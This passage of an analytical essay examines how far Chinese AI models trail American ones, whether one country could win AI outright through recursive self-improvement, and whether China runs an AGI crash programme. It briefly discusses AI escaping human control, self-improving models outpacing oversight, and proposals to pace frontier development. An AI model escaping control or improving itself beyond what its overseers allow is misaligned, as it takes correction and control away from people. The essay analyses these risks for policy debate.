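| Caixin Global, on Stanford's index | Top model from each country, by users' votes | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
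| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight and best closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement arises because some estimates compare open models with closed ones, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two gaps are now roughly the same, because the best open-weight model is currently Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the closed leaders by Raschka's count. The gaps were different in 2024, when Meta's Llama led the open models, and they still don't match exactly because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

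The size of the gap also depends on which Chinese model is tested. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch scores K2.6 higher, at 151.0 against 149.2. On Epoch's data, V4 Pro trailed the first American model of its level by about eight and a half months, and K2.6 trailed by five.

The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 more days had passed.

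### What 2.7 per cent means

Stanford's figure, which produced headlines about near-parity, comes from votes on the website Arena, where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players from game results. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, had about 1,464.

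In a system like this only the difference between two scores means anything. With a difference of d points, the stronger model's chance of winning a comparison is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39 this gives 0.56. So people preferred Claude's answer about 56 times in 100, and ByteDance's about 44 times.

The 2.7 per cent is 39 divided by 1,464, and it is almost meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4 per cent. Claude would still win 56 per cent of the time in either case.

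CAISI's results show the same thing more clearly. On its scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800. GPT-5.5's score is 57 per cent higher, but the 460-point gap means that on a task V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 per cent of the time.

By Stanford's numbers, the American lead grew in the year after February 2025, although Caixin Global reported that the gap had "largely closed". R1 had been only 0.4 per cent behind OpenAI's o1 that month, which is about 6 points, or a 51 per cent win rate for o1. The lead is still small, partly because voters mostly ask everyday questions. Two models that both answer these well will split the votes, even if one is far better at hard problems.

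### Turning points into months

Most people want the gap in months, and there are two common ways to get it.

One way to estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in time is to look up when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. The other is to divide today's gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain. Epoch finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

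The two ways of estimating the lag sometimes agree. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 157.3 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. At 14 points a year, that 5.2-point gap equals 4.4 months. The first American model to score higher than K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 4.4 months before K3.

The two ways of measuring the lag don't always agree. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which scored 149.2, on 24 April 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. The 12.5-point gap converts to 10.7 months. If DeepSeek had released V4 Pro two days earlier, the leader would have been GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6, and the same conversion would have given 8 months. Matching by date gives about eight and a half months on either day, because the American model at V4 Pro's level was still GPT-5, from August 2025.

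Dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress also assumes that the rate is steady, which it hasn't been. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and 13 months later the best American model scored only 127.6. In that period a Chinese developer two points behind could be more than a year behind in time, which is how the gap reached 14 months.

Matching models by date is the better way to measure a current lag, but it needs a rule for models that fall between two others, as R1 did. R1 came out 130 days after the early o1, which it beat, and 34 days after the full o1, which beat it, so either figure could be given as its lag. Epoch's open-weight estimate uses such a rule. Epoch refits its index many times on randomly resampled results and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the trials, which gives a lag of four months. If the open model's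 main score has to be strictly higher, the lag becomes six months.

### Public tests and private ones

The biggest disagreements come from the choice of test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3 several ways in the week it came out. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to coding and to agent tasks, where a model works through many steps on its own. On Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Raschka, using another index, puts K3 95 days behind.

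K3 looked even better on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, beating Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30. The list had 12 vision tests and hardly any serious mathematics.

Developers choose which results to publish, so some flattery is normal everywhere. There is a further problem with public tests, which is that the questions are on the internet. A model may have seen them in training, and a developer can train it on very similar ones without quite cheating. Private tests, whose questions the testers keep back, are harder to prepare for. CAISI's tests of V4 Pro show the difference:

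- On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. These tests are public, and they're also too easy now to separate strong models.
- On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.
- On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, most of whose solvers have never seen the questions, the scores were 46 and 79 per cent.

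DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's implied that it was about eight months behind. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's spring models on coding, but CAISI found that it did much worse than an older Anthropic model on PortBench.

CAISI is not neutral, since NIST, the agency that houses it, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not easily have picked ones that make DeepSeek look bad, and it ran the Chinese models on its own servers at the developers' recommended settings. Epoch AI also warns that its own index may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. The shorter estimates are therefore probably too short. None of these estimates measures how much shorter the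 gap would be without American chip restrictions.

### Models nobody outside can use

All these comparisons use models available to the public, or at least to a tester, but companies finish models well before they release them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it for a limited group of partners on 7 April, and the public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Dating that level of ability from the June release therefore places it about three and a half months too late.

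This doesn't automatically add three and a half months to China's lag, because Moonshot and DeepSeek have unreleased models too. It adds to the lag only if American companies hold theirs back for longer, which they probably do. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing alone could account for an extra month, and that American companies were also holding models back because of legal uncertainty about the models' cyber and weapons-related abilities.

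Held-back models matter more for estimating how long China will need to reach America's current level. In July scaling01 extended the overall Chinese trend and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Moonshot's own trend pointed to late December 2026, with a 90 per cent range that began on 7 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have got there sooner. When its weights came out in November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, it passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Epoch scores Fable 5 at about Mythos's level, but Raschka's index has scored Chinese models more favourably than Epoch's, so this isn't conclusive.

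The same analyst extended both countries' trends to see whether China would overtake. The trends never cross on Epoch's index, but on the Artificial Analysis index they cross in late 2027, and Moonshot passes Anthropic in February. It is too early to judge either projection, but anyone who quotes one ought to name its index.

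## Can one country win AI outright?

No country has won AI outright, and the record up to December 2026 gives little reason to expect one to win through ordinary progress. Leads have lasted months, and rivals have copied nearly every advance. The best remaining argument for a single winner depends on AI systems building their own successors, which hasn't fully happened yet. If that works as well as some people expect, the record so far may not predict what happens next.

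### One phrase, three claims

People who call AI a "winner-take-all" contest may mean that a few companies will take the market, that one state will gain the power to dominate all others, or that two countries will prosper while the rest of the world gets what is left. Someone can believe one of these without the others, as Kai-Fu Lee did.

Lee wrote in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2017 *New York Times* op-ed, that AI is an industry in which "strength begets strength". More data make a better product, which collects more data, and both attract talent that improves the product further. Lee thought the United States and China had already started this cycle and would take most of the profits. Other countries, with many displaced workers and no rich AI companies to tax, would have to depend economically on whichever of the two supplied their software. Chandler (2018),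 in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, quoted a line from Lee's book in which other nations are "left to pick up the scraps".

Lee didn't expect one country to win AI outright. In *The Great AI Duopoly*, an interview with Gardels, he compared AI to electricity and called an AI arms race "a grave mistake". He expected a Chinese technology zone covering much of Southeast Asia and Africa, and an American one covering Europe and Australia.

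The claim about a single dominant state goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. He thought that whether a project gained such a lead depended largely on how quickly a machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before any rival had started. If it took decades, many projects would be at similar levels. Bostrom was writing mainly about a single project, which could be a company's or a government's.

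In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The group was discussing a team with a billion-dollar budget, and he pointed out that even a 1,000-fold rise in its productivity would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. In 2025, American firms spent $490 billion on AI, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion a year, so a sixfold rise in those firms' productivity would be enough to overtake them. But the $490 billion is split among competing companies, and only a government could make them act as one.

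In 2024 two essays applied this claim to countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be as decisive as America's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, when the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought a lead of a couple of years would probably even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more guarded in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, slow its adversaries, and perhaps turn a temporary lead into a durable one, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that joined. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its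 AI plan "Winning the AI Race".

### What a single winner needs

Three things have to be true for one country to win AI outright. Being ahead has to speed up the leader's progress, imitation has to be slow, and the leader has to be able to block its followers, through trade controls, secrecy or force, before they catch up.

A small calculation shows why it matters so much whether a lead feeds on itself. Suppose two rivals start with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9. If both grow exponentially, so that dx/dt = x, the follower stays at 90 per cent of the leader for ever. Now suppose that growth depends on the square of capability, so that dx/dt = x². The solution is

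x = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

where x₀ is the starting value. Under this rule each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Time | Exponential growth: leader and follower | Squared growth: leader and follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 and 2.2 | 10 and 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 and 2.4 | 100 and 8.3 |

The follower trails by a fixed length of time in both cases, though the table doesn't show this. Under exponential growth it reaches any given level about 0.105 time units after the leader, and under squared growth about 0.111 units after. The two cases differ in how much the leader grows during that interval. Most measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models are in months, and a steady four-month gap is consistent with either a harmless lead or a runaway one.

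The squared rule can't hold for long, because it makes the leader infinitely capable at time 1. Something has to stop the growth first, such as a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments. If the leader stops at 100, the follower catches up 0.11 time units later. If one unit is two years, the leader has less than three months to turn its twelvefold lead into a permanent advantage.

The clearest historical case of a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon did not end in domination. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. One member of the reading group suggested that America could have ruled the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. So a country with a monopoly also needs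 the will to use it and enough weapons to defeat its rivals.

### How long leads have lasted

The technical lead has changed hands often. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three periods. OpenAI led in the first, OpenAI and Google traded the top place in the second, and OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the third, in which models work as agents. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites data from the programming tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. These changes are good evidence against a single company winning, but much weaker evidence against a single country winning, because the American companies were mostly losing the lead to each other.

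The same problem affects Graylin's argument about Mythos, the Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it on cyber tests. OpenAI released that model 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead was very short, but only American companies had this ability until at least November.

Followers now catch up faster. In SemiAnalysis's tests, open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match the early version of o1, and 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each period.

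That trend is less impressive given how much faster the leading companies now release models. They released a new model every 213 days on average in the first period, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives gaps of about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. So followers are much closer in months than they were in 2023, but no closer in releases. Many recent releases are smaller steps than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so counting releases overstates how far behind the followers are. Still, a fixed gap in releases, with releases coming faster and faster, is roughly what we would expect to see if the squared rule held.

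Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), found it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their developers had. If a compute advantage compounded, as the winner-take-all argument requires, the gap should have grown from mid-2025 on. Lambert nevertheless expects American companies to pull ahead. Developers increasingly train models on the kinds of work that people do with AI agents, and the companies whose tools people use at work can see most of that work. This is Lee's circle of users, data and better products, applied to programmers instead of Chinese shoppers. Lambert also expects Chinese developers of open models to run short of money first.

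Competitors have imitated leading AI models quickly and charged customers less. Graylin reports that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few per cent of the leading American models at about a tenth of the price. Cursor built one of its coding models on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so American companies are copying too. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March.

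Cheap rivals haven't stopped the leaders from earning money. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue in the 15 months after it released its programming agent, Claude Code, to the public. SemiAnalysis's staff prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests. A country could therefore lose its lead on test scores and still keep most of the income for a while.

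Blocking followers has been the hardest part. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people got access even to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that strict enforcement of American chip controls, including the November rule on foreign data centres, could double America's compute advantage over China in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. Whether the rule will work is still unknown.

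### Who got the money

Lee's claim that the money would go to a few places has held up better. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, which leaves about 20 per cent for everyone else. JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". The American share of compute is about seven times the Chinese share, though, so "duopoly" overstates China's position on that measure.

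Lee was less accurate about companies. In 2017 he named seven that were making extensive use of AI and "essentially owning" its consumer internet markets: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Only Google is now among the three companies with the strongest public models. OpenAI wasn't on the list, and Anthropic didn't exist until 2021. Both have passed Facebook, which shouldn't have happened if strength simply begot strength. Microsoft and Amazon still profit, because they invested in the newcomers and rent computers to them. Lee's claim that a few companies would take the market was partly right. The market is concentrated, but being ahead didn't protect the early leaders.

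Lee's claim that other countries would be left with scraps also partly held up. Most of the investment and revenue did go to the United States and China, but Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced circuits. These businesses are very profitable. A university in Kenya can also download a model that is a few months behind the best, which Lee's account of dependence didn't allow for. No government has yet traded its users' business for welfare payments from Washington or Beijing. Lee expected such deals to follow mass unemployment, which hasn't happened, so it is too early to judge this prediction.

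Lee himself now expects the two countries to lead in different fields. According to VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, he told a conference in San Francisco that China would dominate consumer applications and robot manufacturing, while the United States would keep its lead in business software and research.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, made the fullest case for a contest with no clear winner in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). He argues that America and China are competing in several fields: the most advanced models, the data centres and chips behind them, the technology and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in machines such as robots, vehicles and weapons. Leading in one doesn't guarantee leading in another. America could keep the best models and the most compute while China sells cheaper systems around the world and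 puts AI into its factories. Kahl calls the likely result "asymmetric" AI bipolarity, and thinks it became more likely in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second-best chip to approved Chinese customers.

The evidence so far supports Kahl, but his argument depends on the fields staying separate. If a sufficiently capable model could design better chips, run better factories and find security flaws in an enemy's networks, a lead in models would bring a lead in the other fields.

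### When AI builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build the next, stronger generation of AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Rhodium Group treats self-improvement as a spectrum, from using AI to write code and tune chips, which companies have done for years, to "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention. Rhodium thinks full self-improvement isn't possible yet but may be near.

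Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into its systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025 (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, because researchers may be waiting for experiments to finish. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI itself had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.

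If this continues, all three conditions could change together. Until now the leader's advantage has been its staff, who spread what they know when they change jobs, publish papers and give talks. Once models do the research, a company with a better model and more chips has better researchers and more of them. Their work improves the next model, so the company's lead grows. Imitation gets harder because the company can use its best model privately for months, and rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Blocking followers gets easier if the leader's AI is much better at hacking than theirs is at defence. The reassuring record of the last few years may be a poor guide because it comes entirely from a period when people did most of the research and companies sold access to nearly everything they built.

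How strong this argument is depends on a number that nobody knows. Let I stand for all the research done so far and S for the quality of AI software, and suppose that each doubling of I doubles S a total of r times, so that S = I^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the pace of research is proportional to the quality of the software:

dI/dt = I^r

If r is exactly 1, research grows exponentially and the follower stays at 90 per cent. If r is 2, the squared rule from the table applies. If r is below 1, good ideas become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them, so growth slows and the follower closes in on the leader. Estimates based on past human research fall on both sides of 1.

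The formula also assumes that research needs only thinking. Developers have to test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and a million brilliant AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend a lot of time waiting for them. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that progress could still accelerate a good deal, because some improvements come after the main training run and need little compute. The most important disagreement in the argument is probably over how far clever ideas can replace experiments.

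Even a real acceleration of military progress wouldn't necessarily let one country dominate. Aschenbrenner says America was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, and he expects superintelligence to compress a century of such progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to 20 or 30. But America's measured lead over China is three to eight months. To make that equivalent to 20 years, progress would have to run at 30 times the normal speed if the lead is eight months, and 80 times if it is three.

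The leading country's armed forces would also have to get its newest models before rivals caught up. Graylin says that certifying a model for American national security work can take more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A military that far behind its own country's laboratories would gain little from an eight-month lead. Aschenbrenner answers that hacking doesn't need new factories or weapons, so the first superintelligent systems might disable an enemy's forces before anyone had deployed them widely. That is possible, but it would mean relying on software untested in war to defeat a nuclear power.

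*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an AI Impacts essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that even gradual AI progress could give one side a decisive advantage. It responds to people who expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many countries that trade with and steal from each other and form coalitions against whoever gets ahead. Britain's industrial lead supports his argument, since it came from gradual change and lasted for decades, but it won Britain an empire without ever giving it control over France or Russia.

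Theft would undo much of this. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the algorithms, or the finished weights of an AI researcher, and start its own explosion from the same point. In the example, the follower's 0.9 would immediately rise to 1.0. He was arguing for tighter security at American companies, but until they have it, the risk of theft is also a reason to doubt that an American lead would last. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported in June that Chinese developers were also pursuing self-improving AI themselves.

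### The dispute of late 2026

By December 2026 Americans were arguing over whether full self-improvement gives the front-runner a decisive lead or takes effect gradually. Rhodium Group places Anthropic and many security hawks in the first camp. They think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute, and that delay in tightening controls could give China the lead. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang leads the other camp, which sees self-improvement as another step in normal development and wants to keep selling chips to China so that the country stays dependent on American technology.

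In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for laws that slow companies down enough to keep AI under control, including a "speed limit" to prevent full self-improvement. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and has delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the shortest estimate, America's lead is about three months. The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, since people and older models would keep working, but if America slows down by three months and China doesn't, the lead could disappear. Amodei therefore pairs the wait with export controls.

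Huang answered at a conference in September. 龙 (2026) reported in *黄仁勋发声*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that he described self-improvement as a combination of familiar techniques, such as learning from experience and training on synthetic data, and said people were turning the term into a weapon. He said a company can do this internally but has to test a product before releasing it. That is a reasonable account of how companies release products, but it doesn't address the worry about a lead, which is mostly about what a company does with a model before anyone outside has it.

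Huang also listed failed predictions of doom, including one that AI would write 90 per cent of code within six to twelve months. He was right that this did not happen across the industry in that time. The prediction was too early, but it got the trend right, since AI was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code within about 15 months of the forecast.

Both sides have money at stake, Nvidia in chip sales to China and Anthropic in holding off Chinese competitors. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller accuses the frontier companies of seeking protection from competition and argues that export controls push China to build its own chip industry.

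Other critics take AI's power seriously but still reject the conclusion. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But when Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would let Beijing "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Drones need minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines as well as a good model. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI might escape human control, yet assumes in the passage on China that it would obey the Chinese government.

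### What would settle it

It is too early to judge the claim that AI will give one state a decisive strategic advantage, and people could put off judgment indefinitely by moving the predicted intelligence explosion further into the future. But one related forecast can be checked. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI autonomously building the next generation might be only one to two years away. If people are still doing essential parts of that work in early 2028, his estimate was too short.

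The most direct evidence would be the time between equal improvements when compute stays the same. If that time shrinks with each improvement, r is above 1 and the hawks are right about the most important part of their argument. Public scores don't show this yet. On Epoch AI's index, the best public model gained about 7 points between December 2025 and June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, compared with 14 a year since late 2024. But Amodei dates the acceleration to the summer, and public scores exclude whatever companies keep private. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could see much more, but they may not be able to publish it.

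We would also learn a lot from the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell. If it grows from a few months to a year, comparisons of public models will no longer show who is ahead. China's catch-up times are harder to interpret. If the gradual view is right, Chinese developers will keep matching new American abilities within a few months, while if the decisive view is right, they will start to fall behind. But they might also fall behind because the November chip rule worked, which would show that compute matters without showing that a lead makes it easier to pull further ahead.

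Good evidence of a decisive advantage might arrive only once one country already had it, which is why hawks want to act now. But acting early is also dangerous if Beijing believes that one country can win outright, even if that belief is wrong. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy*, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

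## Was China racing to build AGI without rules?

Americans fear that one country could win AI outright mainly because they think China is trying to. Two claims support that belief. One is that Beijing runs a national project to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The other is that Chinese companies face no rules, so every American rule helps them. Nobody has produced good evidence of the project, although several Chinese companies want to build AGI and the state funds some of the research. The claim about rules was roughly true in 2018 but has been false since 2022, except for the most severe risks.

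### The project nobody found

According to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The first recommendation made in November 2024 by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. The commissioners cited China's broad ambitions in AI but did not document a comparable Chinese programme. Five months earlier, even Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay did much to spread the idea of a decisive lead, had written that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to wake up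 to AGI.

The comparison to the Manhattan Project is specific enough to test. That project put about 130,000 people and $2 billion in 1940s dollars under one American general, with the single goal of building an atomic bomb. A Chinese version would need AGI as a state goal, state money on a comparable scale, and central control of chips and researchers.

### What Beijing wrote down

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the government announced in 2024 and set out in detail in August 2025. It aims to put AI into factories, shops, hospitals and government offices. The 2025 plan sets a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In Transformer's reading, Beijing's most urgent concerns were the economy and an ageing population.

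AGI does appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026 and which runs to 2030. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates the relevant words as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The post took the brevity as a sign that the drafters didn't understand what they were writing about. A simpler explanation is that they weren't sure how to get to AGI or whether it was close, which would also explain why they chose the verb "explore".

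The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is broader than the English one. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a chatbot that can do many tasks.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the party's Politburo had already said in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, that China should attach importance to developing AGI and to preventing its risks. The plan's mention of AGI is therefore a small step up from that statement. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many strong models.

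Some analysts read the same record very differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is pursuing both the spread of AI and AGI in one state-directed project. Georgetown's CSET has made similar arguments for years. Its *China’s Cognitive AI Research* reviewed Chinese scientific papers and found that many credible scholars took AGI seriously and were working under a mandate to win a "first mover advantage". A later report, *Wuhan’s AI Development*, said that DeepSeek's rise confirmed a race to AGI and that the Chinese government shared the goal.

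This is decent evidence that Chinese scientists work on AGI with public money, but much weaker evidence of a crash programme. Governments fund thousands of research goals, and scientists everywhere describe their work in terms that appeal to their funders. The research is also spread over several rival approaches. Many Chinese scientists think a general intelligence has to learn by acting in the physical world, and CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes state-backed centres for this research in several coastal cities and provinces. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models ever bigger will lead to AGI. If Beijing were running a crash programme, he ought to be working on the method that American companies are pursuing, or at least arguing for more chips.

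### The companies that do want AGI

The founders are much less cautious than the officials. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was its goal, and the heads of Zhipu (now Z.AI) and Alibaba have said much the same. This difference misled people about both the government and the companies. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. After Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out in 2026, another article in The Wire China complained that readers had taken arguments like this to mean that Chinese companies weren't trying to build the best models. They were, and by mid-2026 they were only a few months behind.

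Chinese AI companies got their money mostly from sources other than the state. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time it went public, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In January 2025 the Chinese state set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, to spread over many companies. A month later Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, more than six times as much, for AI and cloud computing over three years. A state that had launched a Manhattan Project for AI would not normally leave one company to outspend its fund by that much.

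### Has the state pooled the chips?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working on the same calculation, so a serious national project would have to bring them together. Transformer reported in the spring of 2026 that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise compute.

A few months later, in July, officials did announce something that sounds like it, a plan to join China's computing centres into one national grid. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes the plan as a decades-long effort to make computing as easy to use as electricity. But when chips train an AI model, they have to combine their results after every small step, many thousands of times, so developers put them in one place with very fast connections. Answering customers' questions needs no such coordination, and a distant data centre can do it almost as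 well as a near one. A national grid therefore helps a hospital or a small factory use AI much more than it helps anyone build AGI.

The local plans are also modest by American standards. In *China, long seen as the world's factory*, Deng (2026) reported that the city of Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing in the second half of the year. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about one petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations a second) at the precision Chinese officials usually count, so the target equals about 50,000 H100s. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s running in a single building in Memphis in 2024.

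A secret project would not appear in any published plan, and outsiders cannot rule out a small one. A large one is harder to hide because China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and its best companies are short of chips. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have had to take a visible share of the compute that Alibaba, DeepSeek and others were using.

Altman's claim about 2017 did not hold up. The evidence available by December 2026 also did not support the broader claim that China has a national crash programme for AGI. A narrower version held up, since the state funds AGI research and now names it in its most important plan. The commission concluded that the United States needed its own Manhattan Project because China was racing, and without a Chinese crash programme that argument loses its main support. An American AGI project might still be a good idea, but the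 case for it would need other reasons.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

China's official language on AI changed in 2026, mostly on the question of human control. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping said the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted this with Donald Trump's argument for unfettered development to keep America's edge.

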